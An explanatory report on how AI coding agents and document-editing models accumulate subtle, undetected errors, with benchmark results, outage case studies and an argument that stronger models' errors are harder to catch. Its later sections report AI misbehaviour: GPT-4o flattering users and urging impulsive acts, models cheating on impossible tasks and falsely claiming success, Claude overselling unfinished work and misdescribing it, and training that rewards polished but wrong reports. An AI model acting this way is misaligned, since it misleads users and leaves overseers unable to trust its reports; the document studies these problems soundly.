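If an agent fails 3% of requests, a chain of requests will more likely than not contain a failure by the 23rd request. At 6%, this happens by the 12th. To keep 90% of 20-request chains free of failure, an agent could fail at most about one request in 190, but Claude Opus 5.5 failed about one in 36. An agent can therefore look almost perfect in a few trial requests and still be a poor choice for a long unattended job.

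The formula covers a chain only up to its first failure. Agents recovered from some failures, which is why scores for the final code are 10 to 15 points higher than scores for a clean record. But of the 12,401 tests that failed at some point in a chain, only 27% ever passed again, usually within one or two requests.

### Why one failure makes the next more likely

The assumption that each request is equally likely to fail no longer holds after the first failure. The next table shows how often five of the models succeeded at a request, depending on how many earlier requests were still failing. GLM-5.3 comes from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

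| Model | None | One | Two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.5% | 93.6% | 91.9% | 78.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.8% | 92.2% | 86.0% | 61.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.9% | 89.4% | 78.3% | 69.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 93.2% | 86.6% | 83.7% | 82.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.7% | 84.2% | 75.9% | 66.5% |

Claude Opus 5.5 failed 3.5% of requests when no earlier requests were broken and 21.9% when three or more were. Strong models can be affected too. Claude Opus 5 started with almost as high a success rate as Opus 5.5, but its rate fell the most.

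This doesn't prove that the broken code causes the later failures, because a chain with three failures is probably hard, and its next request may be hard too. So the researchers took requests that came right after a silent miss and had the same model attempt them starting from the developers' correct code instead. They did this for three models, including Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The table gives the share of requests that failed.

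| Model | After a request that passed | After a silent miss | The requests after a miss, started from the developers' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 5.6% |

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, harder requests explain roughly half or less of the increase, and the broken code explains the rest. For Kimi K3, the broken code explains all of it. The samples are small, between 120 and 256 starting points per model, and the effect for Claude Fable 5 could be due to chance. The damage was about as large when the next request didn't touch the missed request's code, which is hard to explain if the damage comes only from new code calling old code. However, the margins of error are so wide that this result may not be meaningful.

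Another possible explanation is that agents write messy code, which is hard to extend even when it is correct. To test this, Cuadron and Gupta gave models the same request on two codebases that both passed all hidden tests. The developers had written one, and the agent had written the other, retrying each request until it passed. Across eleven models, success on the agent's code was on average 1 point lower than on the developers' code. The difference ranged from 3.6 points worse to 0.8 points better, and was clearly more than chance for only three models. Correct agent code is therefore nearly as good a base as correct human code, at least over the 14 requests compared. The comparison favours easier projects because it leaves out those where a model never produced suitable starting code, which was 40 to 64 of the 140 projects for each model.

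If the problem is undetected mistakes rather than messy code, finding each mistake before the next request should stop the spread, without agents having to learn to write better code. In a further experiment, the next request failed much less often once an outside message had led the agent to repair its mistake.

Different models also make correlated errors, meaning they fail on the same cases more often than chance would predict. On the first attempt, all ten models completed the same 46 of the 280 chains, and none completed another 44. If the models had failed independently at their own rates, the expected number of chains in each group would be below one. When two models both failed somewhere in a chain, they first failed at the same request 45% of the time, compared with about 5% by chance. Handing the chain to a different model halfway through is therefore less of a safeguard than it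 would be if the models failed independently.

### Breaking one's own earlier work

In 44% of the chains that failed, the first failure included a regression. Most of these regressions broke something the agent itself had built, typically three requests earlier. In 38.5% of first failures, every test for the new request passed and only older behaviour broke, so anyone who tested just the new feature would have accepted the change.

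Cuadron and Gupta trace one case in cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs. Request 8 was for three decorators, which are short lines placed above a function to change how the program treats it. One declares a command, one adds an argument, and one adds an option. Any of them, used alone, was supposed to turn the function into a command, and GPT-5.6 built this correctly.

Request 9 asked for a way to stack the three decorators on one function, with the command decorator completing the registration. It did not mention decorators used alone. GPT-5.6, working in a new conversation, sensibly searched the project's history for older behaviour to preserve. It found that the decorators were "only just added in the latest commit" and concluded that nobody could be relying on them yet. It rewrote the argument and option decorators so that they only stored information for the command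 decorator to collect. All 41 of the project's visible tests for that part passed, as did the hidden test for request 9. But a function with only an argument decorator no longer became a command, so two tests from request 8 failed from then until the end of the chain.

The agent's reasoning would be fair in most projects, where few people depend on code written that morning. But in a series of requests, the next request often depends on the newest code. The researchers chose this case for its clarity, not at random, but failure was common at request 9, where only 12 of 24 attempts succeeded.

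Besides causing regressions, agents left out part of a request or implemented it wrongly, sometimes by writing correct code that never ran. An AI model sorted the failures into these groups. In an earlier check, two such models agreed on the label only 55% of the time, so the exact shares are uncertain.

The agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, but this hardly helped. Requests submitted after a passing run failed 8.3% of the time, against 8.6% for all submissions, and 59% of silent misses followed a clean run. In at least 43 of a separate sample of 300 misses, the agent's own test output had already shown a failure in a test that later failed in the hidden grading. The agent submitted anyway, perhaps sometimes because it thought the failure predated its changes.

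Agents do catch another kind of error, the kind that makes a test fail. *Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) studied a 21,000-line Python tool that Claude models wrote entirely, including the tests. A project's history contains only finished commits, so Leith searched the recorded sessions for failing test runs that Claude followed with an edit and a passing run. Leith excluded cases where Claude had broken the code on purpose to see whether a test would fail. In 15 of 105 code-writing episodes (14.3%), Claude had made an error and corrected it before committing. Only 4 of the 15 were errors in the program itself. Eight were errors in the new tests, and in the other three Claude had made a correct change but not updated the tests that depended on it.

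The two results are consistent because an agent's own tests can catch slips, where the code does something other than what the agent intended, but can't easily catch a misunderstanding that the tests share. GPT-5.6 was unlikely to write a test for a lone decorator after deciding that nobody needed one. Leith's figure covers only the errors that tests caught in a single project, so it doesn't show how many the tests missed.

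Later work can also build on what an agent tells its user. Leith found at least one factual error in roughly one in every four or five of Claude's replies. Claude was right 94% of the time when it reported or verified a fact, but only 79% of the time when it proposed how to fix a design. Users often base their next request on such proposals.

### How far the chain results carry over

The BOBA-Bench projects are mostly small, and half had at most 424 lines of code when their first chain began. The requests in a chain also depend on one another less than the word "chain" suggests. About 73% used something an earlier request had introduced, but the longest line of such dependencies in a typical chain had only about six links. A large commercial program has more hidden dependencies, though it usually has more tests too.

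Flaws in the benchmark caused some of the failures. AI models wrote the descriptions, and no human has reviewed them yet. When a second AI judge reran the failures that looked doubtful, it attributed 795 of the 4,787, about one in six, to the tests. But another model, or the same model on another attempt, had completed 96% of the failed requests when starting from correct code, so nearly all of them were possible.

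Two features of the design probably make the agents look worse than they would in ordinary use. First, developers normally keep the tests for each accepted change, so an agent working on request 9 could run the tests from request 8, but BOBA-Bench hides those tests. When the researchers made the earlier tests visible in their comparison of foundations, success on the next request rose by 4 to 5 points for the two models with reliable data. Second, the agent starts each request with no memory of the earlier ones. In earlier runs that kept one conversation open for the whole chain, Claude Fable 5 passed every request in 66% of chains, compared with 38% when each request started a new conversation. Three other models also did better with one conversation. The runs weren't designed for this comparison, but they suggest that lost context causes much of the problem.

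The hidden tests miss damage to untested behaviour, so the true rate of regressions is probably higher. The benchmark also leaves out the models that Anthropic and OpenAI released in November 2026, which may fail less often. If a new model halved the best failure rate to 1.4%, about 75% of its 20-request chains would be clean according to the formula.

### Months of project history

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents over longer stretches of development. It uses 100 pairs of versions from 68 Python projects, with an average of 233 days and 71 commits between the older and newer versions. The agents start from the older version and have up to 20 rounds to make it pass the newer version's tests.

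In each round, an "architect" agent reads the list of failing tests and writes up to five requirements. A "programmer" agent then edits the code to meet them. Neither may run tests, but an outside program runs them after every round and gives the architect the new list. This is close to how many software teams work, and it gives the agents far more feedback than BOBA-Bench does.

Regressions were still common. Most of the 20 models avoided them in fewer than a quarter of the tasks, and only two Claude Opus models avoided them in more than half. An agent that can't run tests while it edits will break more things than one that can, so these figures overstate how often agents that can run tests cause regressions. The figures are also old, since the paper dates from March 2026. Each company's models scored higher with every release, and those released in 2026 improved the most.

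Chen and colleagues also compared the agents' code with the developers' code on the tasks that agents solved. They used two automatic measures:

- Pylint checks surface conventions such as the length of lines and the form of names. On this measure, 15 of the 20 models beat the developers more often than not.
- A maintainability index reflects deeper properties such as cyclomatic complexity, which counts the separate routes that a run can take through the code. All 20 models did worse than the developers.

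The agents also changed fewer lines than developers did. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers use the extra lines to add structure that makes later changes easier, while agents make the smallest change that works. If this is right, a reviewer who judges code by how tidy it looks will overrate the agents' code.

This finding seems to conflict with BOBA-Bench's comparison of foundations, in which correct agent code was almost as easy to extend as the developers' code. The index may measure something with little practical effect, or complexity may start to cause problems only after more than 14 requests or only in bigger programs. BOBA-Bench provides more direct evidence because it measured whether the next change succeeded, rather than a property that is supposed to predict success, but it can't rule out a slower decline.

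### Documents that a model edits again and again

Errors also build up when the work is a ledger, a recipe or a musical score. Suppose a treasurer asks a model to split a year's expenses into one file per category, and the model leaves out a train ticket. Each file looks like a proper ledger, and its total matches its entries. The treasurer later asks the model to merge the files and prepare a budget from them. The budget is too low, and nothing in it shows that a ticket is missing.

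*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville of Microsoft, 2026) measured such damage with a benchmark called DELEGATE-52. It covers 52 kinds of professional document, from accounts to crystallography, and uses real files of roughly 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often most of a word). Judging an edited document normally takes an expert, so each task is a round trip. The model makes a change, such as splitting a ledger by category, then reverses it in a separate session. A perfect model would return the original document. A program written for each type of document compares the content before and after and ignores differences that don't matter, such as 0.2 kg in place of 200 g.

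Ten round trips make 20 edits. The table gives the average score for the content that survived.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% |

The three best models lost about 25% of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 models was about 50%. A short trial does not reliably predict how a model will perform on a long job. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, for example, scored almost the same after two edits but were 16 points apart after twenty.

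The losses grew more slowly than they would have if every round trip had preserved the same share of the content as the first. At that rate, GPT-5.4 would have ended at about 56%, not 71.5%. One likely reason is that the tasks repeat, so the content most vulnerable to a given edit is already damaged when that edit is repeated. GPT-5.4 was still losing content after 100 edits, when it was below 60%.

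Models preserved less of larger documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 kept about 91% of a 1,000-token document but 60% of a 10,000-token one. Four models were also tested with tools for running code and editing files, and their final scores were about 6 points lower on average than without tools. Laban and colleagues used a basic set of tools, so a better one might reverse that result.

Python files were the main exception, with 17 of the 19 models preserving them almost perfectly. Laban and colleagues conclude that people can already delegate Python work to models, but they advise users in general to keep monitoring them closely. BOBA-Bench, which is all Python, shows why that advice applies to Python too. To add twenty features to a program, a model must know what the rest of the program relies on, as well as avoid losing anything, which is all that returning a file to its original state requires.

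Nobody reviewed the documents between edits, so some of the damage would not count as subtle failure, since a careful reader would notice if, say, half a recipe had disappeared. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly kept it but introduced errors, such as a changed quantity, that a reader without the original can easily miss. The tested models also date from early 2026 or before, and progress has been fast. GPT-4o scored 14.7% after 20 edits, and GPT-5.4, released 16 months after the tested version of GPT-4o, scored 71.5%.

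Most round trips left the document nearly intact, but a few lowered its score by 10 points or more. These large losses made up about 80% of the total damage. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, only 6.5% of documents had such a loss in the first round trip, but 38% had at least one by the tenth. A user who carefully checks the first result, finds it correct and stops checking will usually have stopped before a serious error occurs.

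## Failures that appear only after release

People who run a benchmark learn of every failure their hidden tests cover, but a company that releases a product to the public has no such tests. It learns of a failure when users complain or a service stops, and sometimes it never finds out. The publicly known cases are therefore an uneven sample, but a few include enough detail to show which checks the fault passed.

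### A model that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company had seen the problem in early usage. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

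The update had been through four kinds of check.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of tasks in maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good, including the tests of behaviour |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Did not block the release |
| A/B test | Ratings and usage by a small number of users who received the new version | Users seemed to like it |
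| Expert testing | Conversations between the model and experienced staff | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Sycophancy was not on the expert testers' list either, and some of them worried more about the model's tone and style. OpenAI released the model because its metrics were good, despite a few people's unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

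The sycophancy probably came from a combination of changes. OpenAI staff test many small adjustments to training separately, then merge them into one update. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

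Two individually harmless changes can cause harm when combined. In a made-up example, an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. Two teams each propose moving a fifth of the total weight from the main signal to user approval.

| Weight on user approval | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (neither change) | 0.80 | 0.60 |
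| 20% (either change alone) | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% (both changes) | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Each team would find that the honest reply still wins. Only the merged version rewards flattery.

OpenAI evaluated the merged version as a whole. Unlike the Mars Polar Lander project, it also had the relevant requirement in writing. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. But nobody had turned that requirement into a test that could stop a release.

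The user ratings had a different weakness. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. For example, a user who is thinking of leaving a job to start a business might get praise for the plan on Monday, sympathy about the boss on Wednesday, and agreement on Friday that waiting would be a mistake. Each reply could seem kind and might earn a thumbs-up, but the user could resign by the end of the week without having heard any objections.

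The fault may even have improved the score, since people tend to like agreement. In the blocked-accounts program, the customers who got through had no reason to complain, but here the affected users may have given the developers favorable feedback on the faulty version.

The model contributed to the harm by writing the replies, although people designed the training and approved the release. The amount of harm is much less certain. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes replies that endorsed harmful ideas, and OpenAI acknowledged risks to mental health. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, but neither of OpenAI's accounts estimates how many of them the update hurt. The explanation of the cause comes only from OpenAI.

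OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to give long-term satisfaction more weight in training. It also planned an optional trial phase for volunteers. Most importantly, it said that behaviour problems such as deception or unreliability could now block a launch even when the measurements looked good. The new tests should catch another sycophantic model, but catching a problem that nobody has named yet would still depend on testers' impressions. OpenAI did not report how often testers had felt the same unease about an update that turned out to be fine, so it is hard to know how far to trust those impressions.

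### Amazon and the outdated wiki

No one disputes that an AI system produced the harmful output in the GPT-4o case, but people can disagree about whether one did when an engineer changes a large service with the help of an AI tool.

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026, according to the Financial Times. Roytburg reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026) that one lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out, opening their accounts or seeing prices. Amazon discussed the outages at its weekly operations meeting on 10 March.

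The Financial Times and CNBC obtained internal documents about the meeting. The table compares their findings, as relayed by Roytburg and by Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), with Amazon's public statement.

| Point in dispute | Reports based on internal documents | Amazon's statement |
|---|---|---|
| AI's part in the outages | "Gen-AI assisted changes" were one factor in a trend of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025 | Only one recent incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
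| What had gone wrong | Among other things, engineers were using generative AI in new ways without fully established safeguards | Amazon's systems let one team's error spread further than it should have |
| New rules | Senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes, and critical parts of the site would get "controlled friction" | Amazon introduced no new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools |

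The Financial Times saw two versions of the document and reported that someone had deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. They may have done so to hide an embarrassing finding or to correct a mistaken draft, and we can't tell which from the two versions alone. Amazon says the newspaper corrected some of its early claims.

Amazon's denial and the original note could both be mostly right. The denial covers a few outages in one week, whereas the note described a trend over months. "AI-assisted" is also a wider category than "AI-written", since it can include a change that an engineer typed by hand on an AI tool's advice. The two accounts contradict each other only on the approval rule, unless Amazon planned such a rule and dropped it.

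In its statement, Amazon connects only one incident with AI, in which an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Yet Amazon calls the cause "unrelated to AI". The newsletter Last Week in AWS mocked the distinction between an AI that writes bad code and one that gives bad advice, and that distinction is hard to defend if the advice led to the outage.

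Amazon has a point, because the engineer could have read the same wiki page and made the same mistake. But someone reading an old page may notice its date, a broken link, or the name of a colleague who left years ago. A summary can lose all of these warnings while repeating the page's contents accurately. If that happened here, checking the advice against its source would have found nothing wrong. Amazon has not described the advice in enough detail to tell. It also didn't say in its statement which tests or reviews the engineer's action passed, so the incident may not count as a subtle failure in the strict sense.

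A similar argument had already taken place over a disruption at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in December 2025. The Financial Times had connected it with Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. GeekWire reported that Amazon blamed a user who had set access permissions wrongly, and that Amazon said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or with none. That is surely true, but it doesn't show whether such errors are more frequent with AI tools. Amazon said it had seen no compelling evidence that they are. According to The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*, Amazon supplied no data that would let outsiders check.

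The available figures don't show how much of Amazon's work involves AI. If the company and the Financial Times were counting the same four incidents, AI tools had a part in one of them, or 25%. That share would look bad if engineers used AI for a tenth of their changes, and rather good if they used it for three quarters. Even with that figure, four incidents would be too few to settle the matter.

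### A fault that waited from July to November

On 12 November 2026, a fault in Microsoft's email system stopped people around the world from reaching their mailboxes. Microsoft has reported no AI cause. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a defect that had been present without visible effect in the gateway servers that handle connections to its email service, Exchange Online. The defect came from a change that Microsoft enabled in July, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*. That change was itself a fix. It had run worldwide for more than three months without trouble, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*.

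The defect caused lock contention. A lock lets only one task at a time use something shared, such as a table in memory, while other tasks wait. A processor with more cores can run more tasks at once, so more of them may wait for the same lock. The problem was therefore worst on the newest and most powerful servers.

Microsoft normally tries changes in a laboratory and on a small part of its network before releasing them widely. Day explains in *Microsoft bug undetected in data centres since July triggered global outage* that Microsoft's tests usually concentrate on older, weaker machines, to see whether an update will overload them. This is sensible for most faults, but lock contention causes the newer, stronger machines to fail first. The simulated traffic also differed from the traffic the servers later received.

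Several ordinary events then coincided:

1. At 01:07 UTC, a routing problem in the eastern United States caused Teams, Microsoft's chat and video service, to switch automatically to the gateway that Exchange Online was using.
2. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service for a routine software update.
3. About 15 hours later, North American traffic reached its daily peak. Servers ran out of processor time and memory and stopped responding.
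4. Automatic systems sent the traffic from those servers to others, which then failed in the same way.

Microsoft says the combination of reduced capacity, extra Teams traffic and peak demand was normal and would have caused no disruption without the defect. Rough arithmetic shows why the fourth step did so much damage. If the servers share the traffic equally, losing 14% of them leaves each of the others with about 16% more work (1 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.16). If another 20% of the original number fail, the extra work rises to about 52% (1 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 1.52). Moving traffic away from a broken server works well when the other servers are sound, but here they had the same defect, much as the Ariane rocket's backup unit ran the same software as the main one. Barriers between groups of servers should have contained the failure but did not, because of a separate problem that Microsoft did not describe in its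 first explanation.

El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that more than 80% of the gateway servers in North America were unresponsive at the worst point. Exchange Online was down for 23 hours and 50 minutes. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports problems in more than 70 countries. Some British hospitals cancelled operations, and the outage disrupted urgent referrals, including for cancer. One consultancy put the economic loss at about $7 billion, though any such estimate is rough. Microsoft found no business messages that were permanently lost.

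The long delay before the fault appeared also made it harder to repair. OpenAI could restore the previous version of GPT-4o because the problem appeared within days. Microsoft's engineers tried undoing recent updates, which had no effect because the responsible change was months old. After finding it, they had to take each server out of service, restart it, install the correction, restart it again and put it back. Waiting traffic overloaded many of the servers as soon as they returned. Microsoft's planned changes include smaller failure zones and a different way of distributing traffic, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026).

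Microsoft's statement that AI tooling did not cause the outage leaves open whether somebody used an AI tool to write the July fix. Amazon's reply is ambiguous in the same way. If people wrote the fix without AI, the outage was, like the Ariane loss, a subtle failure by skilled engineers with an extensive testing programme. Such faults are older than AI coding, so a list of outages that followed AI-assisted changes can't show that AI made them more common. Showing that requires the human base rate, which is how often comparable changes by people working without AI cause comparable harm.

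### What a failure rate would require

An industry survey can ask companies whether AI-generated code has ever caused a failure in production, meaning the live service that customers use. The result is the share of companies with at least one failure, which depends heavily on how many changes each company makes. Most companies could therefore answer yes even if only a small fraction of changes cause failures.

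Suppose that each change has the same chance of causing a failure, independently of the others.

| AI-assisted changes per company in a year | Chance that a given change causes a failure | Companies with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 63% |

The survey result is the same in all three rows, although the code in the last row is a hundred times as reliable as the code in the first. The percentage can even rise while AI code improves, if companies use it for more of their work. If companies had been asked whether human-written code had ever caused a failure, nearly every established one would probably have said yes.

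The answers also depend on what "related to AI" means. One manager may count only failures in which an AI tool wrote the faulty line, while another counts any change that involved AI advice. Amazon's wiki incident counts only under the second definition. Many managers will also be answering from memory, without having traced each failure to the change that caused it. A company that sells testing or monitoring tools has a reason to prefer a broad definition, because it benefits when buyers worry about AI code. Its figures may still be honest, but readers need to know the exact question, how the company chose its respondents, and how many changes the answers are based on.

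To get better data, a company would first record every change it releases, including those that cause no trouble. It would note whether AI wrote the code, advised the engineer, reviewed the result or had no part in it, and how large and critical the change was. When something failed, investigators who did not know which changes involved AI would trace the cause and grade the harm. The company could then compare failures per thousand changes with and without AI, for work of similar difficulty.

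Even this comparison could mislead, because engineers may give the easy jobs to an agent and keep the delicate ones for themselves, or turn to AI only when they are already stuck. A company could address this by randomly assigning suitable tasks to engineers working with or without AI tools, but that gets harder as AI use spreads and fewer engineers are willing to work without it. Controlled benchmarks avoid the problem by giving every agent the same tasks, but they count failed tests, which can range in severity from a misspelt label to a day-long email outage.

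The study would also have to run for a long time, because one that followed each change for only three months would have recorded Microsoft's July fix as a success.

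## The argument that greater capability makes errors harder to detect

Some researchers expect subtle failures to become a bigger problem as AI improves, even though better models generally make fewer mistakes. They argue that a more capable model stops making the mistakes that reviewers and tests notice but keeps making some that they miss, and that people meanwhile trust it with more important work.

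This argument combines three claims that people often run together:

- A larger share of the remaining errors escapes detection.
- A larger share of the accepted outputs is faulty.
- Total harm rises, because AI does more work and the stakes are higher.

Errors can escape more often while accepted work gets better, and total harm can rise even then.

### What the arithmetic allows

Let p be the error rate, the share of outputs that are faulty, and d the detection rate, the share of faulty outputs that a check rejects. Suppose for simplicity that the check never rejects a correct output. Of everything the model produces, a share of 1 − p is correct and passes, and a share of p(1 − d) is faulty and passes anyway. These add up to 1 − pd, so the faulty share of the accepted outputs is

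p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

Here are two invented models.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate (p) | 20% | 5% |
| Detection rate (d) | 80% | 20% |
| Share of errors that escape | 20% | 80% |
| Accepted outputs per 1,000 written | 840 | 990 |
| Faulty ones among them | 40 | 40 |
| Faulty share of accepted outputs | 4.8% | 4.0% |

An error from the newer model is four times as likely to pass the check, but a slightly smaller share of the model's accepted outputs is faulty. The check accepts 40 faulty outputs from each model, and the newer model produces 150 more correct ones.

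At the newer model's error rate of 5%, the detection rate could fall much further, to just under 5%, before accepted work became worse than the older model's. If the newer model had only halved the error rate, to 10%, the check would have to catch at least 55% of errors to keep accepted work as good as before. Showing that accepted work is getting worse therefore requires evidence of how fast both the error rate and the detection rate are falling.

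Total harm also depends on volume. If a company accepts 1,000 outputs from the older model and later 10,000 from the newer one, the number of faulty outputs rises from about 48 to about 404. Harm grows even faster if the company has also moved the model from internal reports to payments. The company also gets ten times as much work done, which may well outweigh the harm if each fault does a little damage that someone can repair. The total number of faults matters more when a single one could be disastrous.

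In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured both how many errors went undetected and the quality of the accepted work. They had 15 models solve problems in maths, general knowledge and logic, then had each model judge the solutions without seeing the right answers. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong maths solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak model, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

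Stronger models' errors escaped detection more often, but their accepted work was still generally better than that of weaker models. On 181 fairly easy maths problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than the smaller Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered out the solutions it judged wrong, the larger model still led by 2.5 points. Over whole sets of problems, filtering usually closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weaker model and a stronger one.

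These models are old, and every problem had one right answer. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found a similar pattern with somewhat newer models on difficult maths. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were all better at spotting errors by Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, than errors by the other two.

### Why the remaining errors might be harder to see

The errors that remain are harder to detect partly because developers and reviewers fix the ones they can see. Suppose a check catches 90% of visible errors, such as crashes, and 10% of hidden ones, such as a list that is no longer sorted. If the two kinds were equally common before the check, hidden errors would outnumber visible ones nine to one after it.

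| | Visible errors | Hidden errors | Detection rate | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 80 | 20 | 74% | 26 |
| Newer model with fewer visible errors | 10 | 20 | 37% | 19 |
| Newer model with more hidden errors as well | 10 | 40 | 26% | 37 |

In the second row, the detection rate has halved although no individual error is harder to spot. The model no longer makes the visible errors but still makes the hidden ones, so fewer errors escape in total. Accepted work gets worse only in the third row, where the model makes new hidden errors. A falling detection rate is not enough to tell the second row from the third.

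Selection also happens when the same work goes through several checks. Han (2026) proves in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* that, unless all errors are equally easy to miss, each further check of the same kind removes a smaller share of the remaining errors, because those are the ones the next check is most likely to miss too. For the older model in the table, a second check like the first would catch only 9 of the remaining 26 errors.

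Selection alone cannot produce the third row, because it adds no hidden errors, but training might. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, makes this case for AI agents that do alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Training on human feedback rewards research that looks correct to the judge, so where the judge is unreliable, the errors that remain will be the kind that people overlook. The paper calls this optimisation pressure.

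Suppose a model earns one point whenever a judge approves its report on a hard question. If it writes a plain analysis, it is right half the time. The judge approves all the correct analyses but only 10% of the wrong ones, because their flaws are easy to see, so the model earns 0.55 points on average. If it writes a polished report that is always wrong but that the judge approves 90% of the time, it earns 0.9. Training will favour the polished report, even if the model has no intention to deceive. The plain analysis would earn more if the judge caught more than 45% of the polished reports.

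The flattering version of GPT-4o is a real case of training towards approval, but it is less clear how large the effect is in general. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on training with automatic checkers, found that a checker's random mistakes mostly slow learning, whereas mistakes the model can learn to trigger can make its progress stall or collapse. It adds that tests on a fixed set of answers may understate how often a model in training exploits a checker, but nobody has measured this directly.

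Bowkis and colleagues also expect outputs to become too complex and too numerous to inspect. A future alignment method might depend on concepts that people cannot follow, and human reviewers could not then find its errors. Even when reviewers can understand the work, their time is limited. A team with 500 hours can spend half an hour on each of 1,000 outputs but only three minutes on each of 10,000. Producing more outputs therefore increases total harm both by adding errors and by reducing the share that reviewers catch.

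The remaining reasons concern how AI errors differ from human ones. Models may share errors with one another more than people do, and they may make mistakes no person would make. For example, an agent might put a test of whether a model is secretly scheming in a file called scheming_test.py, which reveals the test to the model taking it. An experienced reviewer might not think to check the file name. But odd mistakes can also be easy to notice, and reviewers can learn to look for them after seeing them once. The unfamiliarity of AI mistakes is therefore probably a weaker reason than optimisation pressure, unless new models introduce new kinds of mistake faster than reviewers learn to spot them.

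Most of this argument is reasoning about the future rather than measurement. The paper does cite developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts. On an impossible task every report of success is false, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work. Bowkis and colleagues concede that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch.

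Their argument also covers only what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. On other tasks, later events tend to expose mistakes. For example, experiments and a better theory led physicists to give up the aether, the medium in which light waves supposedly travelled. Mistakes in ordinary software usually come to light because it crashes or users complain. The blocked-accounts program didn't crash and users didn't complain, so it had some of the same problem even though its requirement was clear.

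### Work that looks more finished than it is

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt describes something like optimisation pressure from daily use. He worked mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and reports that they often oversold their work, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. His general impression is that models are improving faster at making work seem good than at doing it well, especially when the work is hard to check.

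In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other tasks while it waits, and to let users interrupt the program. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they ran the old, unchanged code. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had really made the conversion, the model said it had not.

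A reviewer may find nothing wrong with any line of such a change. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that omissions were the hardest errors for both people and AI models to detect in written reasoning, probably because a reader has to notice something that isn't there. Greenblatt often used a second model as a reviewer, which helped. But a confident write-up sometimes convinced the reviewer as well, occasionally even when the reviewer's instructions named the type of cheating involved.

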